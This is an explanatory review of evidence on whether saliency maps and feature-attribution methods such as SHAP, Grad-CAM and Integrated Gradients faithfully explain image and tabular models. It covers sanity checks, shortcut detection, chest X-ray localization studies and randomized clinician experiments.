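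Randomizing a network's layers can expose a bad explanation method. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (Valerio and Ticona, 2026) tested saliency maps for six networks that classify cattle photographs. When Valerio and Ticona randomized only the last block of layers, the main maps lost almost all correlation with the originals (−0.070 to 0.105). They also tried an alternative method, LeGrad, on the three transformer networks. LeGrad's maps kept correlations of 0.938 to 0.958, although the predicted disease had changed in 4 to 8 of the 12 images. These maps did change when the whole network was randomized, so they depend on the model, but barely on its last block. Twelve images is a small sample, but the gap is very large, and Valerio and Ticona sensibly left LeGrad out of their main figure.

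### Planted shortcuts

A more demanding test starts with a model that has a known fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), researchers pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to other X-rays, and counted the network as relying on it if the network switched to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and with two other shortcuts, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

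When a faulty bone-age model was given a tagged X-ray, the saliency maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, to an ideal map that marks only the tag. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. But the maps also marked the tag for normal models that ignored it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a user who sees the tag marked can't be sure that the model uses it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

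Shortcuts are harder to detect when the user doesn't suspect them. She may look only at X-rays without the tag, where a heatmap has no tag to highlight. For three of the four methods, the maps of faulty and normal bone-age models differed on such X-rays (similarity 0.35 to 0.39), but this is little help to someone who has only one model. Maps also differ between equally good models. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, networks that differed only in their random starting point gave maps with an average correlation of 0.52. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view of some methods' ability to reveal unknown shortcuts, but it too compares models with and without the shortcut.

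Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of them, so explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only users of a concept-based method rejected it, with a median of 2. That method required someone to name the suspicious concept in advance, so it is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to discovering a problem.

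### Models with known contributions

The OpenXAI benchmark penalized SHAP for computing a different quantity from the one in its answer key. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) avoided this mistake in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*. They wrote 2,000 models as sums of separate parts, so each part's contribution was known, and converted each method's output to the same units before comparing. For example, SHAP reports differences from an average, so they added the average back.

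Some parts of a model combine several features. In x₁ + x₂x₃, for example, there is no single correct way to divide the product between x₂ and x₃, so the test adds the explanation method's values for those two features and compares the total with the true value of x₂x₃.

SHAP did best of the five methods. On models trained on three real tabular datasets (COMPAS, the HELOC credit data and Boston house prices), its error was at most 0.003, where 0 means the contributions have exactly the right proportions. LIME's error ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the synthetic models, all five methods became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew.

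SHAP's definition gives exactly the right answer for a sum of single-feature parts, so its near-perfect scores mainly show that the software computes that answer accurately. The test also requires models that split into separate groups of features, but in large neural networks, almost all features usually interact. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that fails on simple sums shouldn't be expected to succeed on such networks.

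### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can't reliably answer a very common question, namely what the model would do if a feature changed a little. The theorem covers every method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output for this person minus its average output over the baseline.
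- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way near the person and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models alone do not.

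A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a patient's value is 1.0 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the output at 1.0 minus the output at 0. Each of the four models below is linear between the points shown.

| Model near the patient | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1.0 | Output at 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
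| Rising | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Falling | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flat, with a lower baseline output | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An attribution can be zero whether a model's risk increases, decreases, or stays the same when the value is raised. In the last row, the attribution is large even though small changes to the value have no effect.

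Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the model is rising or falling. The first two models have the same attribution, so the rule gives the answer "rising" with the same probability, q, for both. It is therefore right with probability q for the rising model and 1 − q for the falling one. These add up to 1, as they do for a coin flip. According to the theorem, for any two local behaviors, the rule's worst-case probabilities of being right about each add up to at most 1.

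This result covers the worst case, and real networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images. The image results are weaker evidence about ordinary heatmaps, because the test used single pixels, which rarely matter on their own. All eight datasets were chosen for convenience, but this weakens evidence that a method fails less than it would weaken evidence that it works.

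The attributions in the table are correct. An attribution of zero means that replacing the patient's value with the baseline would leave the output unchanged, but it doesn't show how the output would respond to small changes in that value. As an example of this mistake, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero SHAP-style values that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

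They recommend running the model again with the changed input. In the table, trying 0.8 and 1.2 is enough to answer the question. More generally, suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by at least 0.01. By their formula, five random tries would detect this at least 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), with no false alarms. For ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same approach needs about 20,000 tries. That is still practical for many models, but the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features.

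### Why deletion scores can mislead

The deletion test also runs the model on changed inputs, but blacked-out images are so unnatural that the predicted risk may fall because of the black patch itself. It also favors explanation methods that use the same kind of replacement internally, such as a method that finds important regions by blacking them out.

A method called ROAR blacks out the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new network has trained on images with black patches, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information, not that the patches were unfamiliar. But the score describes a different network from the one being explained. Suppose that a text marking and the shape of the image border both reveal which scanner took an X-ray, and the original network used only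 the text. A retrained network could use the border instead and lose no accuracy, so an explanation that correctly highlighted the text would get a poor score.

Neither version shows whether a feature is evidence for the diagnosis. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, explain this with what statisticians call suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being related to the outcome. Their example is a disease that affects blood pressure but is unrelated to age. Imagine that the disease adds 10 points to a reading and old age also adds 10, with all four combinations equally common:

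| Patient | Reading above normal |
|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 0 |
| Young, ill | 10 |
| Old, healthy | 10 |
| Old, ill | 20 |

A model given the patient's age can subtract its effect and be right every time. Without age, it can do no better than chance when the reading is 10, so its accuracy falls to 75%, even after retraining. A deletion or retraining score is therefore higher for a map that marks age as important. The map is faithful because the model needs age, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that old people are more likely to have the disease. Haufe and colleagues show that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to such variables. They see this as a basic failure of the methods, but the methods describe the model. People often want to know about the disease instead, and that requires information about how the data arose.

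A method can also do well on one test and badly on another. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the randomization test, clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on a deletion-style test that replaced patches of the image with blurred ones. Explanation methods often disagree with each other too. Haufe and colleagues warn that a developer can pick the score that makes a new method look good, and that a company required to explain a decision can pick the method whose explanation suits it.

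### Usefulness across three tasks

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether faithfulness scores predict usefulness by measuring both. The study recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images. Most saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them while guessing, so the maps couldn't give away the answers. One control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching regions of the images and did not depend on the model.

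In the first task, the model used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. In the second, the model classified leaves from two plant families, and in the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The scores below compare the accuracy of people who studied with maps to that of people who studied without them, so 1 means the maps gave no benefit. Bold marks statistically significant gains.

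| Map shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers patches in turn) | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients of noisy copies) | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

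With huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps guessed 84.1% of the model's predictions correctly by the last round, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where to look but not what matters there. The highlighted regions of the two foxes looked very similar, and knowing that the model uses the ears doesn't help someone who can't tell which ear shape leads to which prediction.

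Deletion scores did not predict which maps helped. In the two tasks where maps were useful, some of the least useful methods had the best scores. With only six methods per task, this is weak evidence that higher faithfulness makes explanations less useful, but good evidence against choosing a method by its deletion score alone. The experiment was also limited because its participants were lay people who predicted a model's output instead of making their own decisions.

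### Carrying results to another domain

A failure is likely to carry over when it comes from how the method works. Integrated Gradients can copy the outline of a rib into its map for the same reason that it copies the outline of a bird. Success depends more on the model, the images and the question. Grad-CAM was the best method for exposing a snowy background but didn't help with the foxes, so its success with huskies is weak evidence that it would help a radiologist tell a harmless nodule from a cancer.

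The main saliency maps in the cattle study passed the randomization test, but this does not show that the networks had learned to recognize blisters. Valerio and Ticona shrank each photograph to a grid of 16 colored blocks, far too coarse to show a blister, and a simple classifier still recognized 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases. Many of those photographs were close-ups of a mouth held open by gloved hands, so the picture's layout was a clue to the disease. The maps would have passed the test even if the networks had learned to recognize gloves instead. No veterinarian had checked whether the highlighted areas contained lesions, and Valerio and Ticona do not offer the maps as clinical evidence.

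## Medical images: heatmaps compared with expert markings

Researchers usually test a saliency map on a medical image by localization, scoring how well the map matches an outline radiologists drew around the disease. This measures whether the map agrees with expert judgment (plausibility), not whether it shows what the model relied on (faithfulness).

### Ten findings on chest X-rays

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in October 2022. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes it for general readers. They applied seven saliency methods to chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital and looked at ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and lung lesions. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and three others marked the same findings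 to show how closely experts agree.

The study used two scores:

- **Overlap score (intersection over union):** the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them. If a lesion covers 4 cm², the highlighted region covers 10 cm² and they share 3 cm², the score is 3 / (4 + 10 − 3), or 0.27.
- **Hit rate:** how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the reference outline. The three radiologists also marked a single point for each finding, so they have a hit rate too.

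Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap score was on average 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. Its hit rate was significantly worse than theirs on seven of the ten findings and significantly better on none. Its overlap score was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, both hazy areas whose edges are hard to draw. The radiologists agreed best on enlarged hearts, but even there their overlap with the reference was only 0.72, so the hit rate is probably the fairer score.

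Grad-CAM did worst on lung lesions, with a hit rate 66% below the radiologists'. It also had difficulty with other small or irregular findings, and the coarseness of its maps is a likely reason. Grad-CAM produces a grid of about 14 × 14 values and stretches it over the whole X-ray. If the image is 35 cm wide, each cell is 2.5 cm wide and covers 6.25 cm², while a round nodule 1 cm across covers 0.79 cm². A map that highlighted only the correct cell would therefore have an overlap score of 0.13. A long, thin object such as a tube crosses many cells and fills only a small part of each. The model was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but the map's brightest point landed on them only 36% of the time.

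Heatmaps from newer models still match expert markings less well than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on the Stanford images, among others. On 520 findings that the radiologists had also marked, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 57.5% for a convolutional network, the older type of image model, and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The choice of Grad-CAM may partly explain the transformer's low figure, since its heatmaps for that network agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other.

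Hit rates varied widely between findings, which the averages don't show. The convolutional network's hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts in images from the NIH and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in images from two hospitals in Hanoi.

### Eight methods and four criteria

Localization is only one of the things a user might want from a heatmap. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). They set four criteria:

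1. The map should match the experts' markings better than an "average mask", which is the average of all the markings in the training and validation data and is the same for every patient.
2. The map should change when the network's weights are randomized.
3. Two networks of the same design, trained separately, should give similar maps (repeatability).
4. Two networks of different designs should also give similar maps (reproducibility).

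The table lists the collections on which each method passed. For the last two criteria, a pass means a similarity above 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Method | Beats the average mask | Changes with random weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
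| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI (scores whole regions) | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

Every method failed at least one criterion. XRAI was the best at locating the disease and gave the most consistent maps, but it failed the randomization test on both collections because its maps changed too little when the network's learned weights were replaced with random values.

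The criteria are not equally convincing. Separately trained networks can rely on different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. Failing the third or fourth criterion therefore isn't necessarily a fault. The randomization result also depends on the threshold for passing. Arun and colleagues required only that the randomized network's map resemble the original less than the maps of two different patients resemble each other. Guided Backpropagation passed here, although it had failed on photographs.

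The comparison with the average mask is stronger evidence against the heatmaps. On the pneumonia images, the average mask scored 0.465, where 1 would mean that every pixel inside the experts' boxes ranked above every pixel outside. Of the heatmap methods, only XRAI did better, with 0.519. A network trained directly on the boxes scored 0.596, and Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network to locate disease. Two of the smoothed methods matched the boxes better when the network being explained had random weights than when it had trained ones.

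### How much of the score is position?

An average mask does well because chest X-rays all look much alike. The heart is always in about the same place, so a heatmap can highlight it without reflecting anything about the patient. To measure how much this matters, Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the highlighted area of each heatmap, then moved copies of the same size to the center of the image, to a random place and a short distance away. If the original box was no better than the best of these copies, the position of the highlighted area had added nothing.

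On the Stanford images, Grad-CAM and a simpler related method each beat the moved boxes on only two of eight findings. The three radiologists beat the boxes on four to seven, so the test can be passed. In a second collection, from the NIH, a fixed box was right every time for enlarged hearts. Leaving out that finding lowered the simpler method's average score from 0.49 to 0.42.

Qiu also found that technical choices, such as how bright a pixel must be to count as highlighted, often changed the results more than switching to a better method would. Localization scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers describe these choices and the choices match.

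### Other kinds of scan

CT and MRI scans are stacks of images called slices, so a heatmap has to highlight the right slice as well as the lesion within it. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist judged 150 maps from each of two models without knowing which model had produced them. The maps were made with Grad-CAM for a 3D ResNet, which is a standard convolutional network, and from the model's own attention weights for a transformer.

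| Scan | ResNet: right slice | ResNet: lesion core | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: lesion core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Lung CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The gap is far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear because the model and the explanation method changed together. The ResNet was also poor at detecting knee injuries, so it may have learned few useful features for its maps to highlight. On breast and lung scans it was nearly as good as the transformer, yet its maps never marked the core of a lesion. The transformer's maps look much better, but attention weights can also misrepresent what a model relied on, and the study tested only which areas the maps highlighted. The study also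 relied on a single radiologist.

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. On the researchers' own glaucoma images, most heatmaps highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria suggest. On images from other sources, this pattern disappeared, even where the networks' accuracy had fallen only slightly.

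### Predictions that change while the map stays the same

A doctor who sees a familiar-looking heatmap may assume that the model is working as usual. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested this assumption by making subtle changes to chest X-rays and brain scans. They checked whether the heatmap changed when the prediction changed, and whether it stayed the same when the prediction did. Across seven methods on chest X-rays, the highest correlation between heatmap and prediction was 0.25 in the first test and 0.12 in the second.

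They also tested a prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its inner workings. Altering the images did not change the heatmaps, but it reduced the prototype's area under the curve by 8.6%. Area under the curve is a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients with a disease above patients without it. Two radiologists examined 270 pairs of X-rays and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time, so they could not have relied on spotting the alterations by eye.

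The researchers designed these alterations, so the results don't show how often this happens with ordinary scans. An unchanged map can still be faithful, since a model can use the same patch of lung to make a different prediction. Even then, a doctor can't use the map to detect a wrong prediction.

### When the map misses the lesion

The main objection to localization tests is that a map can miss the lesion because the model didn't use it. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the air around the lung. A faithful map would then highlight the tube, much of which lies outside the radiologists' outline, and get a low score. A hospital also most needs the explanation in this case, because the network might miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

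Saporta and colleagues accepted that their own low scores could not show whether the model or the map was at fault.

Explanations have exposed real shortcuts in this way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built networks to recognize the disease on chest X-rays. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) recounts how DeGrave and colleagues examined some of them with saliency maps and with another kind of network, which alters an X-ray to bring out the features that separate one diagnosis from another. Some of the COVID-19 networks relied on the patient's position or on laterality markers, such as the letter "R" that staff place beside the patient's right side. The maps that revealed this would have counted as failures under a localization score.

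This is good evidence that explanations can help researchers audit a model. DeGrave and colleagues were looking for faults and had a second method to support what they saw in the maps. A doctor with one patient and one heatmap is in a weaker position. If the bright spot is on the letter "R", she can reasonably be suspicious, but if it is on the wrong part of the lung, she can't tell whether to distrust the model or the map.

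The objection also applies to maps with high scores. Qiu built a new kind of map by multiplying the classifier's own map by one from a separate network that marks unusual-looking patches of an X-ray. In an exploratory comparison, the combined map overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes. But when Qiu covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed, the combined map matched those changes worse than either standard method did. The separate network has no part in the classifier's decision, so it can make the map highlight a lesion that the classifier never used. Selecting explanation methods by overlap alone risks favoring methods that highlight such lesions.

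### Testing only the correct predictions

Heatmaps are most valuable as a safeguard when the model is wrong, but researchers often test them only on correct predictions. *PulmoX-Net* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. Clinicians reviewed 100 of its Grad-CAM maps, all from correct predictions, and judged that 95% fully or partly matched the expected area. They gave the maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5 and saw signs that the network had attended to an artifact in 9%. The network misclassified about 145 of its 1,347 test images (89.23% accuracy), but the review included none of these errors.

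Whether the heatmap is useful as a warning depends on those missing maps. Suppose 95% of the maps for correct predictions look right. If 90% of the maps for wrong predictions also look right, seeing a map that looks right lowers the chance of an error only from 10.8% to 10.3%. If just 20% of them do, the chance falls to 2.5%. The review is compatible with both the 90% and the 20% rate.

Saporta and colleagues also left false positives out of their main overlap scores, so that the model's mistakes would not lower the maps' scores. That is sensible for measuring localization, but it doesn't show what a user sees when the model is wrong. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which tested a different network on the same radiologist markings, included both false positives and missed findings in its overlap score.

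Counting only the marked findings that a network also detected can change the hit rate considerably in either direction. On the Stanford images, Chapagai and colleagues found that the rate rose from 54.1% over all the findings radiologists had marked to 68.7% over the detected ones for their convolutional network, but fell from 36.8% to 15.1% for the transformer.

Chapagai and colleagues then tested directly whether heatmaps reveal errors. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest compared with the rest of the image, and calculated how often a correct positive finding scored higher on this measure than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The result was 48% at the NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi for the convolutional network, and 52% to 54% for the transformer. Each model's confidence distinguished correct findings from wrong ones better in every case, at 61% or more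 for the convolutional network. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector that already used confidence improved the detector by at most about one percentage point.

In Hanoi, the addition made the convolutional network's detector worse. Among NIH findings with similar confidence, maps that concentrated more on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat them as a sign of error, but in Hanoi such maps were more often right. Both networks had passed the randomization test, so these results confirm that a map can depend on the model and still give no useful warning.

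Part of the explanation is mathematical. In many convolutional networks, including this one, the last step before the output averages a grid of values over the whole image. The score for a disease is

score = average of the map's values + a constant,

where the map is the class activation map, and Grad-CAM displays its positive part. The heatmap therefore divides the score among places in the image. It is not a second opinion on whether the score is right, and a network that mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumor will usually highlight the shadow.

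However, concentration on the chest is a crude measure of whether a heatmap is plausible. More than 97% of the convolutional network's positive findings had maps that concentrated on the chest, so a map on the wrong lung would usually have counted as plausible. A radiologist might notice that the highlighted spot is a rib or a nipple shadow and reject the finding, but no radiologist used the heatmaps to check predictions in the study by Chapagai and colleagues.

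## Clinicians: experiments on decisions made with explanations

Researchers have asked clinicians to make diagnoses and choose treatments with and without AI explanations. Most of these experiments found a small benefit or none, and some can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

### What an experiment has to compare

An experiment's arms are the conditions it compares. Comparing the AI's output alone with the same output plus an explanation measures the explanation's incremental effect, and two further arms make the result easier to interpret.

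| Arm | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| No AI | How well clinicians do unaided |
| AI output alone | The effect of the prediction |
| AI output with its explanation | The incremental effect of the explanation |
| AI output with a wrong or random explanation | Whether the content of the explanation matters |

Suppose clinicians are right 70% of the time without AI, 78% with the AI's prediction alone, 79% with the prediction and its explanation, and 79% with the prediction and a random explanation. Researchers who tested only the first and third conditions could truthfully report that explainable AI raised accuracy by nine points. But eight of those points came from the prediction. Since the random explanation does as well as the real one, the last point probably has nothing to do with the explanation's content. People may just take more care when a system shows them something that looks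 like a reason.

Each arm also needs cases in which the AI is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. An explanation could reduce it by exposing bad reasoning, or increase it by making a bad prediction look well founded. If the AI is right in nearly every case, the average result will hide both effects. An explanation is supposed to protect the patient when it correctly shows the basis for a wrong prediction, as when a heatmap highlights a shortcut the model relied on.

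The order of the arms can also bias the results. In many studies, the same clinicians judge the same cases several times, first without help and last with the explanation. This design needs fewer people because each clinician is compared with herself. But if clinicians improve with practice or on a second look, researchers may mistake the improvement for an effect of the explanation. They can avoid this by assigning clinicians to arms at random or by varying the order.

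### A randomized study with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey based on vignettes (short descriptions of patients). Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) or some combination of these.

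All the clinicians started with two vignettes without AI, to establish a baseline. They then saw six vignettes with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see a heatmap of the X-ray as well.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The model's explanation highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia.

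Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 68.3% to 77.8%. The table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
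| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Clinicians made three judgments per vignette, so a fall of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician over the three biased vignettes. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, most of the fall came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

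With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps therefore did not reverse the full 11.3-point loss. A partial benefit is still possible, since the top of the interval, 7.2 points, is nearly two thirds of that loss.

With the standard model, the heatmaps seem to have added 1.5 points (4.4 minus 2.9), but this difference could easily be chance. If we treat the two changes as independent, its confidence interval runs from about −1.9 to 4.9. The result therefore doesn't prove that explanations help when the model is good.

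Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the biased models' heatmaps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the patient's condition. One possible reason they didn't is that nearly 67% of them did not know AI models could be systematically biased, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive.

The format of the explanations may also be to blame. In the pneumonia example, the heatmap only highlights bone. A clinician has to notice this, connect thin bones with age, and conclude that the model is using age in place of signs of infection. Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might work better. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. If an explanation listed "priest's visit" as a leading factor, almost any doctor would see the problem. But the researchers who noticed the model's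 use of priest's visits were examining it closely, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether busy clinicians would react to a written list.

The online vignettes left out much of what protects patients, which suggests that the survey exaggerates the harm. The clinicians couldn't examine the patient again, order another test, ask a radiologist or see whether the treatment worked. They were also new to the model, while hospital staff who used it for months might learn when to distrust it. Other differences suggest that the survey understates the harm, because real clinicians face interruptions and because half of the AI vignettes came from biased models, which gave participants unusually good reason to become suspicious. The participants were also fairly young (median age 34), and radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better.

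None of this undermines the main comparison, because the researchers assigned the heatmaps at random. The study includes many wrong predictions and three of the four arms. The missing arm, with random heatmaps, would matter more if the real heatmaps had clearly helped.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose explanations were much easier for doctors to interpret. The system looks for features that dermatologists use to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole, such as gray patterns and black dots near the edge. If it finds at least two of these features, it diagnoses melanoma. It also names the features in text and outlines where they are. The system uses the features it names to reach its diagnosis, so the explanation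 does not have to be computed afterwards by a separate method.

The study had 116 clinicians diagnose images in three phases. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw the explanation. The gain from the diagnosis was clearly real, but the 0.9-point gain from the explanation could be due to chance (P = 0.34). Between the second and third phases, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

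With explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. Both changes were much larger than the change in accuracy. The explanation phase also showed clinicians how certain the AI was of each prediction, but they trusted its uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones (6.96 and 6.95 out of 10). Clinicians who were using this information to decide when to rely on the AI should have trusted the uncertain predictions less.

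Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9% with explanations. That increase isn't statistically significant, and the true difference might be zero or ten points, partly because the AI was usually right, so each clinician saw few wrong predictions.

A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose an explanation raises agreement with correct predictions by 2 points and agreement with wrong ones by 5. With only two possible diagnoses, agreeing with a wrong prediction is always a mistake. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy changes by

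0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = +0.6 points.

If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the change is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8 points.

An explanation that makes people more likely to agree with an AI helps on balance only if the AI is right more than about 71% of the time. The same explanation can therefore do some good at the hospital where engineers developed the model and harm at another hospital where the model is less accurate.

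*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found a larger benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation (P = 0.013). The team suggested several reasons why this study succeeded where the first had not. The AI was more accurate, the dermatologists had no extra questions to answer about confidence and trust, and the system displayed only the explanation it was most confident in, whereas the earlier version displayed them all.

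Those explanations are sensible but may be unnecessary, because a true benefit of one or two points would fit both results. Judging from the P values, the confidence intervals are roughly −1 to 3 points for the first study and 0.6 to 5 points for the second.

It is less certain that the explanation caused the benefit. The dermatologists always saw the 16 images with the AI's diagnosis first, then saw the same images again with the explanation. A gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per person, so it would be enough if half the dermatologists each corrected one mistake on the second look. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but cite radiology research that found doctors are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before. This makes memory of particular images a less likely cause, but people can also get better at a task, or at using a new tool, without remembering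 any single image. An additional group that saw only the AI's diagnosis both times would have shown whether the explanation caused the gain.

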